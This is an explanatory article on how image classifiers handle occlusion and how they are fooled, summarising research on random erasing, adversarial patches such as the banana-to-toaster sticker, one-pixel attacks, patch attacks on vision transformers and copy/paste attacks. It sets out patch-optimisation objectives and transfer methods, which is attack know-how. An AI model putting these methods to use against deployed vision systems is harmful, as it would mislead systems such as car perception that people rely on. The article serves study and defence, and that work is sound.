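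In training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce $-\log p_y(x_u)$, which is large when the true label has a low probability on the erased picture. If the face is missing, the network can reduce this loss only by raising the Pomeranian's logit using the fur, the legs or whatever else is left, so it learns to use evidence from more of the animal. Erased rectangles should also stop being a sign of crosswords or cartons, because they now appear in pictures of every category.

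Both papers are about ordinary accuracy at least as much as occlusion. A network that has memorised details of its training photographs does worse on new ones, and erasing parts of them makes memorising harder. Zhong and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines in classifying images, detecting objects and recognising the same person in different pictures. The Cutout paper also reports better performance, and its method adds almost no computing time.

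Jain and colleagues tested the effect on missingness bias directly by training a new ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the tiles blacked out at random. When they removed tiles from test pictures, this network kept its original label far more often than the standard ResNet-50 did. The same training made little difference to ViT-S, which already did well without it. Random erasing during training probably explains part of the gap between ResNet-50 and the newer networks in the earlier comparisons, because DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt normally use it and the classic ResNet-50 recipe doesn't.

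The benefit doesn't always carry over to occluders unlike the patches used in training. CutMix, a relative of Cutout, fills the gap with a piece of another training photograph and divides the label between the two pictures. In tests by Kassaw and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of the CNN ResNeXt-50 from 26.7% to 48.4% when a zebra-print box covered more than half of the object. With real occluders, such as branches, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 48.0%.

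A similar method worked better for ConvNeXt. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) replaces scattered tiles of the training pictures with tiles from other pictures. The retrained ConvNeXt handled missing tiles better in every test, and when the tiles were large, its smaller versions overtook ordinary Swin networks in the same size class. But these tests also used artificial covers.

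The amount of erasing matters too. Gijzen and colleagues trained several networks on pictures with grey covers, setting a different maximum covered share for each network. Each one did best when the test pictures were covered to about the same extent. They therefore built a system that estimates how much of a car is hidden and picks the matching network. It first paints the suspected occluder grey. Compared with ordinary training on covered pictures, the complete system gained 18.5 points on a score that summarises accuracy from light to heavy occlusion. Painting over leaves, for example, doesn't uncover any more of the car, so if that step helps, it must be because the leaves' appearance was causing errors.

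### Current models

A few plain squares now rarely change the label a strong ImageNet classifier gives an image. In tests by Malik and colleagues, hiding a random tenth of the image lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B by less than one percentage point each. A small grey square can still flip an individual label, particularly when the classifier's top two scores were already close.

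Heavier and more natural occlusion remains difficult, including for networks that didn't learn from ImageNet's labels. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested CLIP-type networks, which learn by matching pictures with captions, on 18 classes of vehicle. Scattered occlusion that imitated snow or rain lowered performance more than solid bars or a black area sliding across the picture. On a measure that summarises performance as occlusion increases, one of the smaller networks, PE-Core-ViT-B, scored 47.4% for snow, 44.1% for rain and 68.9% for the sliding black area. A larger version that also used bigger images scored 60.4%, 62.2% and 78.8% respectively.

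Occlusion tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, are more recent. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) presented 1,365 images for testing how these models handle occlusion, and described the set as the first question-answering test made for that purpose. *RRS-10K* (2026) includes a test with partly hidden satellite and aerial images. GPT-4o scored highest at 81.8% and Gemini-3-Flash was second at 80.2%, while many other models scored between 40% and 60% or lower.

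These scores aren't comparable with the ImageNet results. Aerial images are an unusual subject, the models answer questions instead of choosing from 1,000 labels, and a low score on covered pictures may partly reflect mistakes the model would have made without the covering. A more useful test would measure how often covering part of an ordinary photograph makes a model change a correct answer, but that figure seems to be missing for the newest vision-language models.

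## A printed sticker that turns a banana into a toaster

A grey square or a branch sometimes adds evidence for a wrong label, but only by accident. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a small picture to add as much evidence for a wrong label as possible, and printed it as a sticker. VGG16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

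These percentages imply a large change in the logits. In the first photograph, "toaster" had a probability of at most 3%, so the banana logit was higher by at least ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.5. In the second, "banana" had at most 1%, so the toaster logit was higher by at least ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. The sticker therefore shifted the difference between the two logits by at least 8. In the invented example of a clear gazelle photograph, the lion logit had to rise by only a little over 6.

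### One patch for many scenes

Unlike the faint noise that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, the patch changes only one region of the image, but it can change that region completely. It also has to work on photographs the attacker has never seen.

Write $A(p, x, l, t)$ for photograph $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$, after a transformation $t$ that scales and rotates the patch. If $\hat y$ is the target label, here "toaster", the best patch is

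$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big] .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random photographs, locations and transformations. A computer can't work through every combination, so at each step it pastes the current patch into a few random photographs. It then uses the network's gradient to adjust the patch's pixels to make "toaster" more probable.

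Averaging over many photographs and locations lets one patch work in many scenes. A patch optimized for one location in one photograph could rely on accidents of that picture, such as a line in the patch that happens to continue the edge of a table. The line would do nothing in a photograph without the table. Over many scenes such gains cancel out, leaving patterns that raise the "toaster" score in front of almost any background. Randomly scaling and rotating the patch during optimization also filters out patterns that work only at one size or angle.

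The logarithm also makes the search concentrate on scenes where the patch still fails. The derivative of $\log p_{\hat y}$ with respect to the target's logit is $1 - p_{\hat y}$, so a scene in which "toaster" already has 99% probability gets a weight of only 0.01 in the next adjustment, while a scene in which it has 1% gets a weight of 0.99.

### Why a picture of a toaster works less well

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They computed some patches on all five together and others on a single network, and tested them on the same networks. They also computed a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth, to see whether it works on a network not used to make it. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations in 400 random test images and counted how often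 the target label ranked first.

Brown and colleagues report their success rates only in a plot, but *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) gives rough estimates of them. A patch computed on the network under attack had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is a square of about 71 by 71 pixels. Patches disguised to resemble a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate.

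A patch that covers a tenth of the image at a random location will sometimes hide the object, so it is important to compare it with a control. The control, a picture of a real toaster, covered just as much of the image but changed the label to "toaster" far less often. Neither covering part of the image nor showing a toaster can explain the patch's success.

The control also shows that the patch's effect isn't due only to its resemblance to a toaster, because a picture of a real toaster was less effective. Karmon and colleagues point out that these patches look somewhat like their targets, which might make "toaster" seem a defensible label for a picture containing the sticker. The computed patch can also combine and exaggerate whatever the networks respond to, without having to look like a photograph of anything real.

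Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because of how ImageNet classifiers are trained. Each training photograph has only one correct label, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient. The patch changes the label by being more salient than any real object.

The printed test used VGG16, one of the five networks used to compute the sticker, so it doesn't show how well the sticker works on other networks. When the team tried the sticker on a phone app for recognising objects, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They hadn't adjusted the colours for printing, so the weaker result may come from the unfamiliar network, the printer or both. The paper advises readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

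### Noise in the corner

Karmon and colleagues tested whether a much smaller patch could change the label without touching the main object at all. They used Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, and a patch of 42 by 42, about 2% of the image. They placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover anything important. Their search maximised the difference between two logits,

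$$z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{current}},$$

where "current" is whichever label is ahead at that moment. It therefore works directly on the current label's lead.

Karmon and colleagues ran this search both with and without limiting the patch's colour values to the valid range for an image. No photograph can contain a patch with values outside that range, and they compare such a patch to shining a very bright light into someone's eye.

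The first patches were each made for one picture, one location and one target label, with pixel values outside the allowed range. Roughly three quarters of these reached the target label with at least 90% confidence (the paper gives both 79% of 110 attempts and 75 of 100). The target was the top label in 91% of attempts, and the original label was no longer the top label in 98%. But because the patches were made without averaging over scenes, moving one by a single pixel brought the original label back, and they generally didn't work on other pictures.

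The team then averaged over 100 pictures and random locations, much as Brown and colleagues had done. They made patches for 14 target labels under each rule and put each one in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures:

| Result on new pictures | Values outside the valid range | Values within the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| Target label has at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target label comes first | 89% | 74.1% |
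| Original label no longer comes first | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the right-hand column is relevant to photographs. Even there, a patch covering 2% of the image produced the chosen label about three times in four. When the patch changed the original label, the new one was nearly always the chosen label rather than a random one.

Because the patch sits in a corner, these results also show that the label can change while the whole object is visible. A covered face can explain why a Pomeranian loses its label, but this patch has to change the scores without hiding the object. It can do so because the network pools evidence from the whole image, and an extreme response in one place can outweigh the rest.

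A corner patch may still lower the object's own score, because it may also affect how the network processes the object, and the search favored changes that lowered the current label's logit. The published results are mostly probabilities, so they don't show how far each logit moved.

Some targets were much easier than others. With pixel values kept inside the valid range, the "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 98% on pictures of bananas, while the "volcano" patch reached 6%. Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a baseball is easier because it has a distinctive local structure, whereas a volcano depends more on its overall shape. The original picture also mattered. Almost no patch worked on pictures of academic gowns, where even the baseball patch averaged only 18%. The 100 test pictures were spread over many classes, so the average for each class comes from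 very few photographs.

One of the 14 targets was a jaguar, but none was a lion. The jaguar patch averaged 94% on bananas and only 30% on brown bears. These results are weak evidence about gazelles, but they are a reason to test a lion patch on gazelles directly instead of assuming that a patch works equally well on everything. Many of the patches contained recognisable pieces of their targets, such as fur, eyes or beaks.

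### Is the patch salient to the network?

Karmon and colleagues doubted Brown's explanation that patches work by being extremely salient. To test it, they took pictures that a classifier had mislabelled because of a patch and used the gradient to change the whole image until the original label returned. They reasoned that if the patch were the most salient thing in the picture, the largest changes should fall on it.

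The team searched each image for the 42-by-42 window with the largest alterations and found that it rarely overlapped the patch. When they ranked windows by their largest single value, the top window overlapped the patch in 0.4% to 0.7% of cases. Ranking by the total of their values gave an overlap in about 0.1% of cases for patches with impossible colours and about 5% for patches with valid ones.

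If every position is equally likely, a random window of this size overlaps a patch in the bottom right corner about 2.7% of the time. Most of the results are below that rate, but the total for valid patches is about double it. Since ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre, a corner would probably score low even without a patch.

The gradient also measures only how much a small further change to a pixel would alter the score, which is a narrower question than the one in dispute. If a patch has already pushed a feature well past the level where the network responds to further changes, the gradient on the patch can be close to zero even though the patch determines the label. Replacing the patch with the original pixels would measure its contribution, which was clearly decisive because the picture had its original label without the patch. Brown's hypothesis may still be wrong, but the gradients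 show only that this kind of map is a poor way to find a patch.

### A single pixel

The smallest possible local edit changes one pixel. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) searched for such edits with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly replaces them with better ones. Each candidate was a position and a colour, and the search needed only the network's output probabilities. It succeeded for 16.04% of the ImageNet images given to a version of AlexNet. The test had only 150 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. The network gave the new labels an average probability of only 22.91%. The better-known rates of 63.5% to 72.9% come from images of 32 by 32 pixels with ten possible labels, in a version of the CIFAR-10 dataset with added distortions. One pixel is about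 0.1% of such an image, compared with 0.002% of the 227-by-227 images given to AlexNet. Those tests also included images that the networks had already mislabelled. On the original CIFAR-10 images, counting only those labelled correctly beforehand, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%.

A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), also excludes images that the network got wrong before the attack. This is sensible because an image that already has the wrong label can't show that a pixel caused the mistake. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 studies and criticises the field for relying too much on toy datasets. It describes the weakness as more pronounced in low-resolution images and shallow networks. But its abstract calls one-pixel attacks a reliable cause of high-confidence mistakes, which doesn't fit the ImageNet result.

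### Patches on unfamiliar networks

An attacker may not have access to the network that will process the picture. The patch then has to transfer, meaning it must work on a network that wasn't used to compute it.

A patch can transfer between networks because networks trained on the same photographs and labels learn partly similar features. If several of them recognise a keyboard by its rows of keys, an exaggerated version of those rows may raise the score for "typewriter keyboard" in all of them. The attacker can search for such patterns by maximising the target label's average score across networks as well as scenes. This favours patterns that work on every network, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network raises only that network's contribution to the average.

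Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, turned this into a standard test. They computed ten patches, each with a different target label, using AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. Each patch was a 50-pixel square, covering about 5% of the image. They pasted each patch into 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs, rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and moving it up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. Anyone can test a new network on the resulting 50,000 images without computing a patch.

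The table gives a selection of their results. The last column is the share of images for which the target label was among the network's top five:

| Network | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target first | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
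| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained against faint noise | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The patches transfer, but they lose most of their ability to make the target the top label. On GoogLeNet, the target ranked first in 9.0% of cases, about a fifth of the rate for ResNet-18, which is equally accurate without a patch. This is still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. The top-five column suggests that the patch often raised the target's score on GoogLeNet, but not enough to rank it first.

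The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret because these patches lie near the middle of the picture, where they often cover part of the object, and even a plain square there would cause some mistakes. Pintor and colleagues also tried random patches and found that a network's ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted its accuracy with them. It predicted accuracy with the computed patches less well, so some networks were more vulnerable to those patches than their ordinary accuracy would suggest.

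The last network in the table had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on pictures containing noise computed to fool it. It lost 15.5 percentage points of accuracy but almost never gave the target label. Perhaps the patch affected this network mostly by covering part of the picture, and its pattern mattered little. A transfer test only measures resistance to patches made for other networks, so a patch computed for this one might be much more effective. Pintor and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark as a quick first check.

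In an extended test of 127 networks, changes to the training pictures intended to improve robustness didn't generally help against patches. Networks trained on much more data did best, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. The accuracy of the strongest network in the detailed comparison fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%, and it gave the target label for 0.8% of images.

### Do vision transformers resist patches better?

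Vision transformers were far more robust than ResNet-50 to missing tiles, and several early papers reported that they also resisted faint computed noise better than CNNs. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises the usual explanation, which is that transformers combine information from the whole picture while CNNs rely more on local features, so a local disturbance should harm a transformer less. Computed patches are a hard test of this idea because a patch can fill exactly one of a transformer's tiles.

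Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50 after training both with the same recipe. This precaution was worthwhile, because in a smaller experiment they found that the choice of normalisation method alone could substantially change how often a patch fooled a ResNet. They tested only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, and measured the share that received a wrong label after 16-by-16-pixel tiles were spoiled either by ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, or by computed pixels:

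| Tiles changed, out of 196 | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-S fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 32, ordinary corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, ordinary corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, ordinary corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, computed | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, computed | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, computed | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S copes better than ResNet-50 with ordinary damage but much worse with tiles whose pixels are computed to fool the model. One such tile covers only 0.5% of the image, yet it fooled DeiT-S more often than severe corruption of the whole picture did. Each tile was computed for one picture and one location, and any wrong label counted as a success. When the attack had to produce a particular label, one tile succeeded on 24.9% of pictures for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

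Gu and colleagues trace both halves of the result to self-attention. The weight that tile $i$ gives to vector $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}/T}},$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is a score computed from the two vectors and $T$ is normally 1. This is the softmax function again, so a high enough score can take nearly all the weight. Suppose one of 197 vectors scores 8 and the other 196 score 0. The first then receives about 94% of the weight, and the rest of the picture shares 6%. An ordinary corrupted tile usually gets a low weight, so the network largely ignores it. A computed tile can be made to get a high one.

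Gu and colleagues tried raising $T$ to spread the attention more evenly. In the invented example, $T = 2$ would reduce the dominant vector's share from 94% to 22%. Raising $T$ made DeiT more resistant to patches and only slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, which supports their explanation.

Results from other designs also support the attention explanation. Mixer, a network that also divides the picture into tiles but has no attention, was fooled 31.36% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin was about as robust as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suspect that a single tile can't dominate Swin's attention because each tile reaches only its own small window in each layer. The weakness therefore seems specific to transformers in which every tile can attend to every other.

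### When the patch doesn't line up with the tiles

The results in the table are for patches that fit the tile grid exactly. When Gu and colleagues computed patches of the same size for random locations, where they usually overlap several tiles, the share of pictures that fooled DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. That is still higher than the share for ResNet-50, so alignment explains only part of the difference.

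Alignment with the tiles matters more when a finished patch is moved. Patches shifted by one pixel fooled DeiT-S in less than 0.3% of cases, while patches shifted by 16 pixels, exactly onto the neighbouring tile, fooled it in about 8%. For DeiT-Ti, a smaller version, the figures were about 2.5% and 29%. On ResNet-50, almost no patches worked after either shift.

These patches would be of little use as printed stickers, because a sticker in front of a camera won't stay aligned with the grid. An attacker would again have to average over locations and angles, which usually requires a larger patch. The single-tile experiments reveal a weakness in the network's design, but they don't measure how well Brown's kind of sticker would work on a transformer.

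ResNets were easiest to fool with a patch near the centre, even in pictures whose main object was in a corner, while on DeiT the patch worked about equally well everywhere. Gu and colleagues suggest that ResNets are more vulnerable at the centre because central pixels can influence more of their units.

### Why the ranking can reverse

Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a stronger attack. Their method picks the tile that receives the most total attention in the fifth layer, then adjusts that tile's pixels. The adjustment can include a second goal of attracting more attention to the tile. For CNNs, which have no attention, they picked the location with a gradient map instead.

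On 2,500 ImageNet pictures, attacking one tile reduced accuracy to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. The gap was much smaller for larger networks, with DeiT-B at 18.95% under the full attack and ResNet-152 at 22.64%.

The team then limited how far each colour value in the tile could change, on the usual scale from 0 to 255:

| Largest change allowed | DeiT-S still correct | ResNet-50 still correct |
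|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32 levels | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128 levels | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |

The transformer is more robust than the CNN to weak changes, but less robust to strong ones. Which model is more robust also depends on how the changed pixels are spread out. When Fu and colleagues changed 0.5% of the image's pixels, all in one tile, DeiT-S still classified 7.89% of pictures correctly and ResNet-50 24.00%. When the attack could scatter the same number of pixels over the whole picture, DeiT-S classified 3.57% correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.16%. This explains much of the disagreement with the earlier papers, which had mostly tested weak noise spread over every pixel.

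Gu and colleagues still found the transformer more vulnerable to weak changes of up to 8 levels in a single tile. The attack fooled DeiT-Ti on 11.2% of pictures and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found the opposite for networks of the same two types. The most likely reason is a difference in training, since Gu's team retrained the ResNets with DeiT's recipe while Fu's team used the official versions of both. Fu's accuracy figures also include pictures that a network mislabelled before the attack, and their method chose the tile that looked most promising to attack. Gu's results are therefore better evidence about the designs themselves, while Fu's tell us more about the networks people downloaded.

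These measurements come from networks released by 2022, so they don't show how vulnerable the strongest classifiers of 2026 are. Morshed and colleagues still list the weaknesses of transformers as a priority for research on one-pixel attacks. A single tile affected DeiT and Swin very differently even though both are transformers, which is a good reason to test each new design directly. For vision-language models the test would have to change, because experimenters would have to decide whether an answer such as "a banana next to a strange sticker of a toaster" counts as a mistake.

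## Everyday objects pasted into a picture: the bee and the traffic light

An attacker who computes a patch can set every pixel in it, but one who uses a copy/paste attack can only choose which natural picture to paste and where to put it. This makes it harder to change the label, but easier to understand what caused the change. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, but labelled it "fly" with 97% confidence after they pasted a traffic light into it.

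### From coloured circles to a traffic light

The idea of using a traffic light came from computed patches. Patches like Brown's toaster sticker contain a lot of fine, noisy detail that is hard to describe. Casper's team wanted patches that a person could put into words, so they used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet's categories. They adjusted values inside the network rather than adjusting the patch's pixels directly, since the network tends to produce things that look like objects. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

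The patches that changed the label from "bee" to "fly" contained coloured circles, so the team hypothesised that the network labels a bee with colourful balls as a "fly". They then looked for a natural object with coloured circles and tried a traffic light.

In the original photograph, "fly" had a probability of at most 45%, so the bee logit was higher by at least ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. With the traffic light added, the fly logit was higher by at least ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.5. The traffic light shifted the difference between the two logits by at least 3.7, compared with at least 8 for the toaster sticker. The label was easy to change because the network was already unsure about the photograph, but a shift of 3.7 would also overturn a much larger lead.

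"Traffic light" is also an ImageNet label, and choosing it would have been defensible, like choosing "tennis ball" for the Pomeranian. The network instead chose "fly", although there is no fly in the picture.

### What a natural object can test

People who look at a computed patch can misjudge why it works. The coloured circles might raise the score for "fly", but so might a less obvious pattern that the search added with them. Another of the team's patches looks like a crane (the bird) but makes the network label the image "pufferfish". Its colours and markings also somewhat resemble a pufferfish's, and these may stand out more when the patch is pasted in at a small size.

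Nobody adjusted the photograph of the traffic light to fool this network, so it can't contain a hidden pattern designed to do that. If the circles had been irrelevant, pasting in the photograph would probably have failed. Its success therefore supports the hypothesis, and does so more strongly than the success of another computed patch with circles in it would.

A traffic light has coloured lamps and a dark, upright casing with straight edges, and it is unclear which of these features affects the label. To test them separately, one could paste in the same traffic light with grey lamps, or coloured balls without a casing.

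The published examples were also selected. For this attack, the team tested up to ten natural pictures on 50 photographs of bees and printed the six photographs in which confidence in "fly" rose most. Even if a pasted object only moved the fly logit up or down at random, with no effect on average, the best six of 50 would show an average rise of about 1.6 standard deviations. The examples show that pasting in a traffic light can change the label from "bee" to "fly", but not how often it does.

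The effect also seems to depend on the bee. The team computed patches to change the label from "traffic light" to "fly", and these looked different from the patches for bees. Pasting bees into photographs of traffic lights didn't change the label to "fly". When the team generated pictures to raise only the fly score, little in them resembled a traffic light. So the network doesn't seem to have learned simply that coloured circles mean "fly".

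The formula for ResNet-50's logits suggests why an unrelated object can decide between two insects. Subtracting the bee logit from the fly logit gives

$$z_{\text{fly}} - z_{\text{bee}} = b_{\text{fly}} - b_{\text{bee}} + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{c=1}^{49} (w_{\text{fly}} - w_{\text{bee}})\cdot h_c .$$

Wings and legs probably raise the "bee" and "fly" logits by similar amounts, so their effects mostly cancel. There may be little other evidence to separate the two labels. A traffic light can change the result without looking like a fly, either by activating features that have more weight for "fly" than for "bee" or by weakening features that favour "bee".

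Similarly, the team found that pasting a blue object into photographs of Indian elephants could change the label to "African elephant".

### How little a photograph of the target usually does

Pasting a small photograph of an object into a picture usually does not make a classifier give the picture that object's label. Casper and colleagues shrank natural photographs of randomly chosen target classes and pasted them into random ImageNet pictures. The target class received an average probability of 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they used pieces cut from the centre of such photographs. An even spread over all 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001.

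Computed patches are far stronger. The team made 100 patches with the generator, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine different objects. The target's average probability was 31%, even though printing and photographing had weakened the patches. That is about 130 times the baseline, but the comparison favours the patches because the team tested only the best ones.

The baseline isn't a direct control for the bee, because most randomly chosen pairs of labels have little in common. A photograph of a fly would probably have a larger effect on a picture of a bee than on a picture of a teapot. A proper test of the traffic light would compare its effect with those of a fly and several unrelated objects in the same 50 photographs.

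### The whale and the baseball

Carter, Olah and three colleagues had used this approach two years earlier in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study of InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They collected millions of activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a picture) and arranged them on a map so that similar ones lay close together. For each cell of the map, they generated a picture of what the network was responding to and estimated which labels this response supported.

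In such a map, the team found that one of the features supporting "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball. Carter (2019) wrote on Google's research blog that the network seemed to confuse the ball's red stitching with the shark's open mouth. When the team pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark".

This test used one photograph. MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?* compares the pasted ball to a postage stamp in the corner of the picture. It also reports Olah's view that saboteurs are unlikely to use this method, because there are easier and subtler ways to fool a network.

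The same maps led to two other label changes. Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan changed the label to wok, and pasting part of a train into a picture of a snorkeller changed it to scuba diver. Exxact, a hardware company, explains on its blog that the train was chosen because the features that distinguished scuba divers from snorkellers were near others that looked like parts of a locomotive.

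The noodles seem to work for a different reason. In *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah describes them as a case where the model relies on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it. Noodles and woks often appear together, but putting noodles in a frying pan doesn't make it a wok. Baseballs and sharks rarely appear in the same photograph, so the baseball probably works because part of it looks like part of a shark.

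### Searching a quarter of a million pictures

In all of these cases, people had to study generated pictures and guess what to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this step in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), looks for natural pictures that affect a network much as computed patches do. They tested it on a ResNet-18.

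For the pair bee and fly, the method first computes ten patches that make bees look like flies to the network. It runs each patch through the network on its own and records the vector $v$ of averages that the last layer uses to compute the logits. It also records a vector $u$ for each of 265,457 natural pictures, then compares the two kinds of vector by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} .$$

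A value near 1 means that the two pictures activate the network's final features in nearly the same proportions. The method excludes any natural picture for which "fly" is among the network's ten highest labels, since a picture of a fly wouldn't reveal anything surprising. It pastes each of the 300 most similar remaining pictures at a random location into each of 50 validation photographs of bees, and keeps the ten pictures that most raise the network's confidence in "fly". This takes 15,000 edited photographs, while trying every natural picture would take more than 13 million for each pair of labels.

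The results depend heavily on the choice of pairs. In the main experiment, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 labels with the five labels that the network most often confused with it, judged by average probability. They tried ten pictures for each of the 5,000 pairs, making 50,000 attempts. They counted an attempt as successful if pasting in the picture raised the share of photographs given the target label by at least 50 percentage points.

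A second experiment used 100 pairs of unrelated labels. The team tried to get images of ten kinds of clothing, such as jeans and trench coats, labeled as ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. They chose these categories because clothing often appears with people, and a vision system in a car must not miss a pedestrian.

| Pasted pictures | Pairs of labels | Successful pictures |
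|---|---|---|
| Chosen by SNAFUE | 5,000 similar pairs | 6.9% (3,451 of 50,000) |
| Cut from photographs of the target | Similar pairs | 10.4% |
| Chosen by SNAFUE | 100 clothing and traffic pairs | 0.1% (1 of 1,000) |

The 6.9% comes from the best ten of 300 candidates, and the method had already selected those 300 from a much larger collection, so it isn't the rate at which natural pictures would change a label by accident. The team also seems to have measured success on the same 50 photographs it used to choose the best ten, which would make the results somewhat better than on new photographs.

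The pictures in the second row, which actually showed part of the target, worked more often than SNAFUE's choices after equally strict selection. Even so, only about one in ten produced the target label in at least half of the photographs.

The 10.4% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier baseline of 0.0024, which is an average probability rather than a share of successful pictures. The earlier test also used random pairs of labels, unselected pictures and smaller patches, which covered about 6% of the image, compared with about 15% in the SNAFUE tests. A patch that large may hide much of the original object, which may partly explain some of the label changes.

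Weaker successes, in which a pasted picture produced the target label in at least one photograph, were much more common. At least one picture did this for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs and for 87 of the 100 unrelated pairs. Of the natural pictures used for the unrelated pairs, 54% did so. One success in 50 photographs may only mean that the network's original label for that photograph was already uncertain. By comparison, computed patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, even for unrelated pairs.

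This is the closest large-scale evidence on whether adding a natural object could change a classifier's label from "gazelle" to "lion". If lion isn't among the five labels that the network most often confuses with gazelle, the pair matches neither experiment. The two animals are more alike than a trench coat and a fire engine, but less alike than a gazelle and an impala. A natural picture would probably change the label to "lion" in a few photographs of gazelles, but fail in most. Even a small picture of a lion might often fail.

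### What the search found

SNAFUE found natural pictures that worked for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the team knew of, including the whale and the bee. In most cases, these pictures resembled the objects that people had chosen. This independently supports the earlier examples, which could have been lucky guesses or quirks of one network. The new test of the whale attack also used 50 photographs instead of one.

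Some of the new cases probably reflect patterns in the training photographs. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope changed the label to "carton", and pasting a young child into a picture of a tandem bicycle changed it to "tricycle". Cats like to sit in boxes and children ride tricycles, so the classifier may have learned to associate cats with cartons and children with tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these cases to biases in the dataset.

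Other effects seem to come from similar-looking patterns. Black and white birds raised the score for "killer whale", parallel lines raised it for "spatula", and red or orange cars raised it for "fiddler crab". The team suggests that the network represents these things similarly. No experiment that changed the training photographs supports either explanation, so dividing the effects between the two is plausible but not certain.

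The search also produced flawed results. To change the label from "hippopotamus" to "Indian elephant", it selected pictures of African elephants. These passed the filter because the network didn't rank "Indian elephant" among its ten highest labels for them, but an Indian elephant's features were plainly visible, so the association is hardly surprising. In another case, the pictures that changed the label from one dog breed to another contained brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the team couldn't tell which of these mattered.

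### A seal, a boat and a shark

The pasted seal and boat mentioned earlier can decide one label and barely affect others. They come from a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale". *Where do Models go Wrong?* covered parts of this photograph to test which ones were responsible for the mistake. Covering only the seal reduced the probability of "killer whale" but didn't change the label. Covering the seal, the boat and the other areas that the paper's method highlighted restored "great white shark". Covering areas that the method didn't highlight made the mistake worse.

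In the 40 other shark photographs, pasting in the seal and boat usually raised the "killer whale" score only slightly, and the paper reports no change of label. The pasted traffic light, however, did change a label.

The surrounding objects could probably determine the label in the original photograph because the classifier's scores for the two labels were close. In the other 40 photographs, the shark label probably scored far enough ahead that a small change in the scores did not alter the result.

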